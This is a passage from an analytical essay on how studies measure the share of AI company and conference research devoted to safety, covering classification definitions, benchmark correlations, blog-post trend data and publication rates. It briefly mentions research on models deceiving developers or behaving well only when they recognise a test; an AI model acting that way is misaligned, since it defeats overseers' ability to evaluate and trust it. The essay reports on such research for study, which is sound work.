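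On the other view, safety is a separate subject that grew because language models became more capable. Roytburg and Miller describe two research communities with different methods. Safety researchers attack a model to find out how it could fail catastrophically, while ethics researchers audit systems for bias in real use. Roytburg and Miller regard the split as harmful and want the two sides to share methods, for example by using interpretability tools in bias audits. But if the communities are that separate, a new safety paper does not necessarily replace an ethics paper.

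The conference data fit separate growth better, at least for the number of papers. Ethics lost ground only relative to safety, falling from 90% of the combined total to 49% while its share of all papers rose. The best evidence for displacement is a recent dip at the seven machine learning and language conferences, where ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025. Yet even that is higher than in 2020, when the share at those conferences was probably around 3%. (The three ethics conferences published only 138 papers that year, so most of the 318 ethics papers must have appeared elsewhere.)

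Safety research could still have displaced ethics research in ways these counts don't measure. Some researchers who entered safety might otherwise have worked on ethics, and funding, political attention and jobs can shift well before the number of papers does. The study also does not sort papers by the authors' employers. At the leading AI conferences in 2022, 63% of papers had no company author, so the frontier companies could have cut their ethics research sharply without changing the totals much.

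## Interpretability and papers that serve both safety and capabilities

Some research can make a model both safer and more capable, so a count of safety papers depends on whether it includes such research. The largest topics of this kind, interpretability and training on human feedback, make up 50 of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues counted. Excluding either one would change the total at least as much as the coding error that the study corrected.

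### How the counts define interpretability

Delaney and colleagues count only mechanistic interpretability, and they put some closely related work elsewhere. For example, they discuss representation engineering under honesty, along with attempts to find out what a model knows but does not say. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that stand for an idea, such as honesty. The honesty category has only three papers, so moving all of them to interpretability would raise that category's share from 24% to at most 28%.

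Strauss and colleagues put interpretability and transparency in one category, which covers any method for explaining a model's behavior or decisions. A paper could therefore qualify even if the researchers never looked inside the model. But the search could miss mechanistic work, because its terms include "interpretability" and not "interpretable". It would find Anthropic's 2024 paper "Scaling Monosemanticity: Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet" only if the abstract contained a listed term, such as "safety" or "bias".

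Ahmed and colleagues treat explainable AI as part of responsible AI. To check their classifier, they used a keyword search in which "interpretable AI" and "explainable AI" mark a paper as responsible AI, while "model interpretability" and "feature importance" are on the list for AI in general. The search could therefore put two papers on the same subject in different categories because of a phrase in the abstract.

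| Count | What it includes | Interpretability papers | Category share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Research clusters on interpretability, all institutions | About 5,000 of 15,197 | 33% |
| Delaney and colleagues | Mechanistic interpretability, three companies | 19 of 80 | 24% |
| NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers, 2019–2026 | Interpretability without explainable AI, all institutions | 657 of 2,328 | 28% |
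| Strauss and colleagues | Interpretability and transparency, five companies and six universities | Shown only in charts | Not stated |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Explainable AI within responsible AI | Shown only in charts | Not stated |

The three known shares are fairly close, but this is weak evidence that the counts agree. Each is a share of a different set of safety papers, and the conference count groups explainable AI with truthfulness and reliability, outside safety.

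Delaney and colleagues also give inconsistent totals when describing Anthropic's share of the interpretability papers. The corrected version lists 19 papers but says that Anthropic produced "12 out of the 17". The first version had 17, so they probably forgot to update the sentence. Anthropic wrote 63% of the 19 papers if neither of the two added papers was its own, and 74% if both were. Adding the three Google DeepMind papers that Arthur Conmy identified would lower the range to 55–64%. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers in every case, so a change in what it publishes could change the whole category.

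### Research published only on the web

Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles with its own website. Databases such as OpenAlex and Scopus leave out papers that exist only on company websites, so searching them will miss these articles, even if the search handles company names well.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" is one of these papers. Ahmed and colleagues praise it and Gemma Scope, a set of interpretability tools from Google DeepMind, as contributions by industry. But neither could appear in their data, which contain only peer-reviewed papers up to 2022.

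A researcher who searches the website by hand will find the articles but must still decide which ones are papers. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the June edition of a series of short reports, the interpretability team asks readers to treat the results like preliminary findings that a colleague shares at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". The team adds that it will probably never write papers about some of them. Delaney and colleagues nevertheless counted earlier updates as papers. Each edition can contain several posts, so it could count as no papers, one paper or several. One of the June posts comes from the Anthropic Fellows Program, so the researcher would also have to decide whether fellows count as company authors.

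### Interpretability as safety research and as general science

The case for counting interpretability as safety research is that developers may not be able to tell a model's goals from its answers. Delaney and colleagues expect better tools to help developers find out whether a model has dangerous abilities or is deceiving them, and then decide whether to release it. Developers could also look inside a model after safety training to see whether the training removed a tendency or only hid it.

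"Scaling Monosemanticity" is their main example. It identified patterns inside a medium-sized Anthropic model that corresponded to concepts such as unsafe code, deception and power-seeking, and showed that strengthening or weakening a pattern changed the model's behavior. The paper acknowledges that these results make a safety use plausible but do not yet demonstrate one.

A later example is closer to practical use. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Looking inside the model is one way to investigate whether this is happening.

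The case against counting interpretability as safety research is that it is general science, which engineers can use to build better models. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that poorly understood systems are harder to improve. They cite a 2023 paper by Poli and colleagues, who drew on interpretability research when designing an alternative to part of the transformer. Delaney and colleagues also write that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research.

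On current evidence, interpretability has a stronger claim to count as safety research than training on human feedback. Delaney and colleagues describe the economic benefits of interpretability as indirect and hard to predict, whereas training on human feedback has already made chatbots much more useful. But this compares whole topics, and papers within a topic can differ in how clearly they serve safety. A paper on how a model adds numbers and a paper on detecting lies could both count as mechanistic interpretability, although only the second has an obvious safety use.

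### A shift toward practical safety work

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda also says that his team at Google DeepMind has moved toward work that is more directly useful for safety. The team now tests its methods on tasks related to safety problems in current models. He announced the change in two blog posts, which most paper counts would leave out.

A change like this strengthens the case for counting a team's work as safety research, but it could make interpretability appear to shrink. A paper on reading a model's internal activity to detect lies might be classified under honesty, and one on reading it to detect sabotage might be classified under control. If five of the 19 interpretability papers had been of this kind and Delaney and colleagues had put them in other safety categories, interpretability's category share would have been 18% instead of 24%, with no change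 in the amount of safety research.

Delaney and colleagues exclude work on systems already in use, so their count could entirely omit a paper about a monitor for a released product. Strauss and colleagues would include it. A future count that uses the narrower definition could therefore show a decline in safety papers just as the research became more useful for safety.

### Six hard examples

The table below applies three definitions to six kinds of paper. "Stated" means the answer follows from the published criteria or examples, and "judgment" means a reader has to interpret them. The answers concern only a paper's topic, not whether the study's search would have found it.

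| Paper | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 paper on following instructions with human feedback | Yes, human feedback (stated) | Yes, alignment (stated) | Probably not (judgment) |
| Anthropic's Constitutional AI | Yes, human feedback (stated) | Yes, alignment (stated) | Yes (stated) |
| A test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon | Yes, safety evaluations (stated) | Yes, testing and evaluation (stated) | Probably (judgment) |
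| A study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users | Probably, honesty (judgment) | Yes, post-deployment risks (stated) | Probably (judgment) |
| An audit of racial bias in a chatbot | No (stated) | Yes, ethics and bias (stated) | Yes (stated) |
| A benchmark of mathematical reasoning | Probably not (judgment) | Probably, testing and evaluation (judgment) | No (stated) |

If a company published only these six papers, its safety share would be 100% under Strauss and colleagues' definition and 67% under each of the other two. The matching 67% figures would be misleading, because Delaney and colleagues would include the OpenAI paper and leave out the bias audit, while Ahmed and colleagues would probably do the reverse.

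OpenAI's paper is hard to classify under Ahmed and colleagues' definition, which includes aligning AI with society's values. The paper is mainly about getting a model to do what its user asks, which may or may not serve those values. Constitutional AI is easier to classify because it trains a model on explicit principles and because Ahmed and colleagues name it as an example of company research in the field.

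Sycophancy is hard to categorize even when a definition mentions it. Delaney and colleagues discuss it under honesty, as chatbots telling users what they want to hear. A 2023 Anthropic study linked the behavior to human feedback, because people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so the study could just as easily go in that category.

Strauss and colleagues include sycophancy in their definition of post-deployment risks, but they report that several papers on sycophancy and persuasion, some of them well cited, ended up in alignment and other categories. Their count for the post-deployment category is therefore too low. Their separate keyword search for high-risk areas avoids this problem because it looks for sycophancy and persuasion in papers from every category.

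How the reasoning benchmark is classified depends most on how its creators describe it. Strauss and colleagues include performance benchmarks under testing, but only if the paper concerns safety or reliability. Delaney and colleagues would probably leave the benchmark out unless its creators presented it as a way to study scalable oversight, which is the problem of how people can supervise models whose knowledge exceeds their own. They place scalable oversight in their human feedback category.

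### Moving human feedback out of safety

Delaney and colleagues put 31 of the 80 safety papers under human feedback. Removing them leaves 49 papers and raises interpretability's share from 24% (19 of 80) to 39% (19 of 49). Interpretability moves from a distant second to the largest category, with almost twice as many papers as robustness, the next largest.

The category need not move as a whole. It includes methods that companies already use in their products and more speculative ones such as debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person judges the result. Debate has little commercial use so far, so there is a stronger case for keeping it under safety. The table includes a hypothetical case in which about half of the category moves. The last column assumes that the companies' total number of papers stays the same.

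| Papers no longer counted as safety | Safety papers left | Interpretability's category share | Relative change in the safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 24% | None |
| 15 on human feedback | 65 | 29% | −19% |
| All 31 on human feedback | 49 | 39% | −39% |
| All 50 on human feedback or interpretability | 30 | 0% | −63% |

A similar calculation is possible for the conference papers, and here the total is known. Of the 55,794 papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2,328 are on safety, and 457 of those are on alignment training, the closest category to human feedback. Removing the alignment training papers lowers safety's share of all papers from 4.2% to 3.4% and raises interpretability's share of safety papers from 28% to 35%. The effect is smaller than in the company data because alignment training makes up only a fifth of the conference safety papers, while human feedback makes up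 almost two-fifths of the companies' safety papers.

### Using benchmarks to draw the line

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) propose a measurement to replace arguments about the boundary between safety and capabilities research. Most of them worked at or with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They define safetywashing as presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They test whether models score better on a safety benchmark simply because they are more capable.

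They began with 12 benchmarks of general ability, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. The capabilities score of model *i* is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, a weighted sum of its rescaled results. Among the 26 chat models, this score accounted for 71% of the variation in the results.

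Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if they are opposite. They called anything below 0.40 low. For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. In the table, a higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse.

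| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | The model gives good answers in conversation, according to an AI judge | 0.79 |
| GPQA | The model answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer the model's answers | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | The model treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
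| BBQ, ambiguous questions | The model does not fall back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | The model resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | The model does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | The model lacks knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study largely tracked general capability. By this test, research that makes people prefer a model's answers would be hard to distinguish from capabilities research, while research on bias, sycophancy and dangerous knowledge would count as safety. Delaney and colleagues instead count work on human feedback as safety research and exclude most work on bias.

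GPQA is an example of a reasoning benchmark that could count as either safety or capabilities work. Its creators wrote that its difficulty should make realistic experiments on scalable oversight possible, but Ren and colleagues found that its scores measure little beyond how capable a model is. Supporters of scalable oversight can answer that the benchmark only provides questions for an experiment, which might test whether a person can get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do. Ranking models by their GPQA scores does not measure that.

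A similar objection applies to human feedback. A correlation across models shows that better models tend to get higher scores, but a paper may improve the score without making the model larger. In OpenAI's 2022 paper, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ren and colleagues accept that comparing methods on the same model can separate the effect of a method from that of a better model, but they argue that researchers and companies often stop doing this once a benchmark becomes popular. OpenAI's result also does not show whether the answers were safer or more useful, since people may prefer an answer for either reason.

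Researchers also have to decide what counts as safe before they can apply the test. WMDP has a strong negative correlation with capability because Ren and colleagues give a model a higher score for getting fewer questions right. If they scored it like GPQA, its correlation would be strongly positive too. Both benchmarks test knowledge, and researchers can't tell from the correlation which knowledge a model should lack.

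One benchmark's result is also not enough to classify a whole topic. The ambiguous questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, have a correlation of −0.37, but the questions whose text supplies the answer have a correlation of 0.77. BBQ's creators included the second set for comparison, yet Google DeepMind has reported it as a measure of safety. Tests of machine ethics differ just as much, with a correlation of 0.82 for recognizing moral considerations and about −0.50 for behaving ethically in text-based games. A researcher would have to check what each paper measures, which is much more work than reading titles and abstracts.

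Some of the correlations are also imprecise. With only 26 models, Discrim-Eval's correlation of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so it could fall on either side of the 0.40 threshold. The results can change with newer models. Ren and colleagues suggest that some older robustness tests once measured something separate from capability but no longer do.

They left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their test does not cover the topic where it is most needed. It also cannot detect what they call "safety by association", in which people treat a paper as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it. This may happen with Anthropic's interpretability papers, since the company is known for its focus on safety.

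In the 2026 count of conference papers, a language model also scores each safety paper on a seven-point rubric for how central safety is to the work. An interpretability paper on detecting deception could therefore score higher than one on how a model does arithmetic. Readers could see how the total changes with a stricter cutoff, but the scores depend on titles and abstracts, where researchers choose how much to emphasize safety.

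## How the safety share has moved at each company

Most counts so far combine several years of papers, so they can't show whether a company's safety share is rising or falling. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 8, 2026) plots the share over time for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It shows the share falling at Anthropic and rising at the other two, the reverse of what many people in AI safety would expect.

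### Finke's method and results

Finke wanted to test a common ranking of companies by how much they do for safety, which puts Anthropic first, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tied for second, and Meta further down. Finke used a program to collect titles and dates from Anthropic's and OpenAI's blogs and from Google DeepMind's index of publications.

| Company | Items collected | Years covered | Average per year | Safety share over time |
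|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts | 2016–2025 | 6 | Rising |
| Anthropic | 86 blog posts | 2021–2025 | 17 | Falling |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers | 2023–2025 | 78 | Rising slightly |

A Google language model, Gemini Flash 3, estimated from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to 0 or 1, which is stricter than picking the most likely topic. An item rated 45% safety, 30% capabilities and 25% other would count as non-safety, even though safety was its most likely topic.

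Titles alone are weak evidence of what a paper is about. A reader couldn't tell from the title of Anthropic's 2025 post "Putting up Bumpers" that it proposes a way to catch and fix misaligned models. Finke doesn't report comparing the model's choices with a human reader's, so the error rate is unknown.

To turn these yes-or-no labels into a curve, Finke fitted a spline regression for each company. A piecewise-linear spline is a chain of straight segments that join end to end. In the usual form of such a model, the probability p(t) that an item published at time t is about safety follows

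log[p(t) / (1 − p(t))] = β₀ + β₁B₁(t) + … + βₖBₖ(t)

Each B is a fixed function covering part of the period, and fitting finds the β values that make the observed labels most likely. Items from neighboring months help estimate the same segment, so the curve jumps around less than a plot of yearly percentages would.

The shares appear only in a chart, and the text describes whether they rose or fell without giving percentages. Finke calls the decline at Anthropic "very robust" and the biggest surprise in the data. One suggested explanation is that safety research remained as important inside the company while the teams behind products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began to publish more. Finke still concludes that Anthropic's reputation for safety is based mostly on the period around 2023, and that someone judging only current output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

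A second version of the study adds a warning that the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlap or almost overlap. This weakens any ranking of the three companies, but a company's own trend can be clear even when its interval overlaps with another's. The evidence for a decline at Anthropic therefore depends more on whether the data are complete than on this overlap.

### Posts missing from the Anthropic data

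The counts for Anthropic are probably incomplete. A reader pointed out that the program seemed to have collected posts only from the company's main research page and skipped its *Alignment Science Blog*, which has a separate web address. That blog lists six entries for 2023, 11 for 2024 and 37 for 2025, so the number of missed posts could have grown quickly just as the safety share on the main page was falling.

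The main page is missing fewer than 37 research posts, because some of the 37 also appear there and at least two are announcements, one about a new team and one about a fellowship. When the reader asked Claude for examples of posts that appear only on the alignment blog, 12 of the 15 it gave were from 2025, and none was older than November 2024.

With counts this small, 12 posts can change the trend substantially. Suppose, as an invented example, that Anthropic's main page had 20 posts in 2023, 13 of them on safety, and 20 in 2025, eight of them on safety. The safety share would fall from 65% to 40%. Adding the 12 posts to 2025, all counted as safety, would raise that year's share to 20 out of 32, or 63%, and nearly eliminate the decline.

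Anthropic describes the blog as a place for research notes and early findings that don't warrant a full publication, so a study of finished papers could reasonably exclude it. But the rest of the Anthropic data also consists of blog posts, and applying the same rule to them would remove much of what the study counted. Finke accepted the criticism, planned to include the blog in a new version, and released the model's classifications so that others could check them.

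The evidence that Anthropic's safety share has fallen is therefore weak. The share on its main research page may well have fallen, but any drop there would partly reflect the company's choice of website for each post.

### Google DeepMind's science papers

Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research that has little to do with chatbots, including work on biology, mathematics and the weather. A second objection was that these papers increase its total and make its safety share look low compared with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which do less of this work.

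Suppose a company publishes 100 papers, including 15 on safety and 40 on science. Its safety share is 15%, or 25% (15 of 60) without the science papers. The first figure describes the company's research as a whole, and the second is fairer for comparing it with a company that only builds language models.

Science papers distort the trend only if their proportion changes. If the same company publishes 60 science papers the next year and the same number of other papers as before, its overall safety share drops from 15% to 12.5%, while its share excluding science papers stays at 25%. A slight rise like the one Finke found at Google DeepMind could come from more safety papers, fewer science papers, or both.

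The labels Finke released offer a partial remedy, because Gemini sorted titles into safety, capabilities and "other". Dividing safety papers by safety plus capabilities papers would leave out the "other" group. Someone would have to check how the science papers were labeled, though, since a paper about a model that predicts protein structures could easily look like capabilities research. Finke asked whether removing research unrelated to language models would settle the matter. The critic thought it wouldn't, because the companies keep most of their work on frontier language models private.

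### Posts and papers as units

Finke thinks the study's biggest fault is that it treats every item as equal. Google DeepMind's index only lists papers, while putting a post on the front page of a company website is a decision about publicity. OpenAI also seems to be more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. If a company puts most of its safety papers on its blog but only a few of its other papers, the blog's safety share will be high regardless of how the company's researchers spend their time.

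Differences in publishing habits matter most when comparing companies. A trend within one company is still valid if its habits stay the same, but habits change. If a company starts writing a post for every product improvement, its safety share will fall even if it drops no safety projects.

A more basic problem is that Finke's data probably include only some of OpenAI's research posts. They contain 59 posts, while the data of Wilfley and colleagues include 52 research articles that OpenAI itself had tagged "Ethics & Safety". If the 59 were all of OpenAI's research posts, up to 88% of them would carry that tag. Nobody has checked whether the program found old and new posts equally well. If it missed more of the early safety posts than the recent ones, OpenAI's safety share would appear to rise for that reason alone.

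Finke suggests using preprints instead of blog posts, which would also make it possible to include companies without a tidy list of their research. The second version adds a proposal to weight each paper by its number of authors. This would bring the measure closer to the work involved, but it would give enormous weight to reports on new models. If a company published two safety papers with three authors each and one model report with 300 authors, safety would make up two-thirds of its papers but only 2% of its author credits.

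### How much of a change could be chance

Even a complete list of posts can be too short to show a trend. If a company's posts have a steady underlying chance p of being about safety, the share in a year with n posts will usually land within this distance of p, at 95% confidence:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Anthropic averages 17 posts a year. If its true safety share is one half, the share measured in a single year has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points either way. It could be 30% one year and 70% the next with no change in what the company works on. Two such years would have to differ by about 34 points for the difference to stand out from chance.

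The margin of error is about 40 percentage points for OpenAI, which averages six posts a year, and 11 points for Google DeepMind, which averages 78. It is somewhat smaller if the true share is far from one half. Google DeepMind's yearly share, which rose slightly, is therefore the most precisely measured of the three, but its data cover only three years.

Accidents of timing, such as a safety project finishing in January instead of December, can change the safety share even if the company's priorities stay the same. Because the aim was to count every post and not a sample, chance can be ignored when describing what appeared on the website, but not when inferring a change in priorities.

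Finke's regression gives stronger evidence of a trend than these yearly figures suggest, because it uses all of a company's posts at once. A steady decline over five years can be convincing even if no two neighboring years differ clearly. But the confidence intervals account only for chance, not for a missing blog. Collecting more posts from the same incomplete page would narrow the intervals around a wrong estimate.

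### Newer counts of safety papers

Finke recommends the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) as a much better version of the same exercise. The July 2026 edition includes the most recent counts by company, and it covers Meta. But it counts only safety research and doesn't give the totals needed to calculate a share, so it can't replace Finke's study.

| Safety publications | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to May 31 | Total |
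|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The definition is close to that of Delaney and colleagues and excludes capabilities research, papers on hallucinations and the documents that accompany new models. Code, data and model weights can also count, though companies nearly always release them with a paper. Of the other five companies in the index, Alibaba Cloud has four publications and xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have none.

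Anthropic's safety output almost tripled between 2023 and 2025, so if its safety share fell over those years, its other publications must have grown even faster. That would fit Finke's suggestion about product teams.

At OpenAI, the count rose sharply from 2023 to 2024 and then fell slightly, which fits a rising share only if the comparison starts in 2023. At Google DeepMind, the count fell from 13 to nine while Finke's share rose slightly. The two figures could both be right if the company's total output fell by a larger percentage than its safety output, but the numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference. If papers appear independently of one another, a fall of that size is within the normal range of variation. The increases at Anthropic and OpenAI from 2023 to 2025 are larger than chance would usually produce.

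The 2026 counts cover five months. At the same pace for the full year, Anthropic would reach about 19 papers, Google DeepMind 17, OpenAI 12 and Meta seven. Google DeepMind's total would be nearly double its 2025 figure, but that projection is based on only seven papers and is little better than a guess.

Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list up to July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute extended it from there. Stein-Perlman selected papers strictly and considered the spreadsheet unreliable, so a difference between early and late 2025 may only reflect the change of compiler. The counts also depend heavily on judgment. For example, Anthropic's alignment blog has 11 entries for 2024, the same number the index lists for the whole company, but 37 for 2025, when the index lists 20.

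### Meta

Finke left Meta out because it lacks a similarly convenient collection of publications and because Finke considered it less important than the other three companies. Nobody has published a reliable safety share for Meta, and the available counts of its safety papers differ widely.

The Future of Life Institute found nine safety papers from Meta since the start of 2023. ETO's *AI safety* page, which uses a trained classifier and a much broader definition of safety, lists 124 articles with at least one Meta author from 2019 to 2024, fewer than Microsoft's 326, IBM's 241 or Amazon's 194. The different years explain only a small part of the gap between nine and 124. The rest comes from the broader definition, from counting papers Meta wrote with others in full, and probably from classifier mistakes. At the classifier's average precision, only about 90 of the 124 would be about safety,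 and precision is likely to be lower for a company whose research is mostly about other things.

Dividing either number by a total from another study would not give a valid safety share. Strauss and colleagues counted only generative AI papers, credited them fractionally and didn't search Meta's website, so dividing ETO's 124 by their Meta total would overstate the company's safety share.

Calculating Meta's safety share would require a count of all its AI articles from the same database and years. ETO's count averages about 21 safety articles a year. With hypothetical totals of 500 and 1,000 AI articles a year, the safety share would be about 4% and 2%. Meta would have to publish very little AI research for its share to be high based on ETO's count.

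Meta's trend is also unclear. Its yearly counts of zero, five, one and three fit either a slow rise or no change. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta has added loss of control to the risks its safety framework covers, but three papers in five months are too few to show whether its research is moving in the same direction.

### Comparison with the whole field

Safety's share of ML research has risen across the field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives the safety share of accepted papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as 0.3% in 2019, 1.5% in 2023 and 6.1% in 2025. Silva and Oduro found a similar rise at ten conferences. Xue and colleagues grouped papers by the similarity of their text instead of starting from a definition of safety, and report that safety and robustness topics grew fastest.

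The companies' safety output has not grown at anything like this rate, at least by the count in the *AI Safety Index*.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at the three conferences | 101 | 370 | 744 |
| Share of accepted papers | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| Safety publications by the four companies | 22 | 39 | 39 |

Conference safety papers increased more than sevenfold in two years, while the companies' publications nearly doubled and then stopped growing. Part of this difference comes from how the lists were made. A language model can read 12,000 abstracts as easily as 6,000, but a person compiling a selective list by hand has limited time and may become choosier as more papers appear. The difference is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't reliably measure how far the companies have fallen behind.

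Most of the growth in safety papers came from researchers with no link to the frontier companies. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* also counts the safety papers linked to a list of known safety organizations, fellowship programs and funders, which includes those companies. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. A rising safety share at conferences is therefore poor evidence that the share is rising at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

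The definition of safety also affects how fast the field appears to have changed. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers overlook deskilling and addiction, uses a broad definition that includes information hazards and effects on mental health. By its count, safety rose from about 9% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2022 to about 12% in 2025. That is an increase of about a third, while the narrower share at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR grew sixfold over the same years. A company's safety share could likewise rise steeply under a narrow definition and hardly at all under a broad one.

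The trends also depend on where each safety share started. The field's share was near zero, so it could hardly fall. Anthropic began as a company devoted to safety research and later built a large business around its models, so its share had much more room to fall. If the field's share rose and Anthropic's fell, the two could move closer together while Anthropic still devoted a far larger proportion of its papers to safety than the average AI group.

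## What a published share reveals about research effort

Most readers of a safety share want to know how much of a company's research effort goes into safety. Research effort means the staff time and computing a company spends on a topic, whether or not it publishes the results. The Future of Life Institute makes a modest inference from publications to effort when it explains why its index tracks them, writing that safety research by companies "reflects a meaningful investment in understanding and mitigating these risks".

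Inferring a company's share of effort from its share of papers requires several assumptions. The papers have to fairly represent the work the company finishes, the company has to publish safety work and other work at the same rate, and an average safety paper has to take about as much effort as any other paper. If these assumptions hold, a company whose papers are 15% safety spends 15% of its effort on safety. Many people go further and treat the 15% as a sign of the company's priorities.

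### The effect of unequal publication rates

The publication rate is the fraction of a company's finished work on a topic that it makes public. Let s be safety's share of effort, a the publication rate of safety work, and b the publication rate of everything else. If projects are of similar size, safety's share of the published papers is

q = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

The relationship is easier to see in odds, meaning safety work divided by other work:

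q / (1 − q) = s / (1 − s) × a / b

The ratio of safety papers to other papers a company publishes equals the ratio of safety work to other work in its actual effort, multiplied by a/b, where a is the fraction of its safety work that it publishes and b is the fraction of its other work that it publishes. Because only the ratio of a to b matters, a company that publishes 80% of its safety work and 40% of the rest has the same published safety share as one that divides its effort the same way but publishes 8% and 4%.

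Suppose a company puts 10% of its research effort into safety and publishes 80% of that work. Safety makes up 15% of its papers if it publishes 50% of its other work, but 47% if it publishes only 10%, even though the split of effort is the same. The table also shows the reverse calculation, from papers to effort, for a company whose papers are half about safety.

| Ratio a/b | Published share if safety gets 10% of effort | Share of effort if half the papers are on safety |
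|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1.6 | 15% | 38% |
| 8 | 47% | 11% |
| 10 | 53% | 9% |

A company can therefore raise its published safety share by publishing less of its other work. In the same example, cutting b from 50% to 25% raises the published share from 15% to 26%. If a/b stays constant, though, the published share rises only when safety's share of effort rises, so the published share can show the direction of a trend correctly even when it is far from the actual share of effort.

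### How much capabilities work stays private

The best evidence that b has fallen concerns Google DeepMind. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had new internal rules, including a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) adds that the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the company wanted to protect its lead.

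The critic who objected to the science papers in Finke's study thought the problem went well beyond one company. The critic believed that frontier companies rarely publish research that would improve frontier models, but that many still publish safety work, even when it has commercial value. Finke had expected companies to publish at least the successful results after about six months.

Delaying non-safety research raises safety's share of published papers much less than never releasing it can. Suppose a company's research output doubles every year, and it publishes safety papers at once but holds back all others for six months. It then publishes the other papers at about 71% of the rate it finishes them. If safety gets 10% of the effort, its published share is 14%. Even if research output quadruples every year, the share is only 18%. Permanently withholding other papers can make a small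 safety effort account for half of what a company publishes, which a steady six-month delay can't do.

A new embargo affects the safety share most in its first year. A company that finishes two safety papers and eight other papers a month would normally publish 24 safety papers and 96 others a year, a safety share of 20%. If it puts a six-month embargo on the other papers, it publishes 24 and 48 in the first year, and the share rises to 33%. The next year the share returns to 20%, though the company's research output hasn't changed. If Google DeepMind's embargo began around the time of the news reports, the last year of Finke's data would fall within such a temporary rise.

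Moving staff can have a similar effect. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that most of the researchers who wrote the AlphaFold papers, on predicting the shapes of proteins, had been reassigned within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Publishing is usually safe for science papers but not for work on a commercial model. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, with ten on safety, 40 on science and 50 on its main model. Each finishes one project a year, and the company publishes 80% of the safety and science projects but 10% of the model projects. Safety makes up 18% of its publications. If 30 of the scientists move to the model, that share rises to 33%, even though the same ten people are working on safety.

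### Safety work that companies withhold

Companies also keep safety research to themselves, which lowers a. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so publishing it would help competitors. Foreign governments could use it too. And some teams don't want to write a paper.

Researchers said that Google DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models did worse, along with work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A paper on how easily a model gives in to a jailbreak could fit either description. DeepMind's new rules may therefore have lowered both a and b, but none of the reports has numbers for either. Protecting a technical lead should be a stronger reason to withhold capabilities work than safety work, so a/b probably rose, but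 this is an inference from motives.

Publication rates also differ within safety research. Delaney and colleagues consider mechanistic interpretability fairly unproblematic to publish, whereas some research on robustness to attacks could help attackers get past a company's defenses. They counted 19 papers on interpretability and ten on robustness. If the companies had published 80% of their interpretability work and 40% of their robustness work (both rates are invented), they would have finished about 24 interpretability projects and 25 robustness projects. Interpretability's nearly two-to-one lead in papers would then be due entirely to differences in what is safe to publish.

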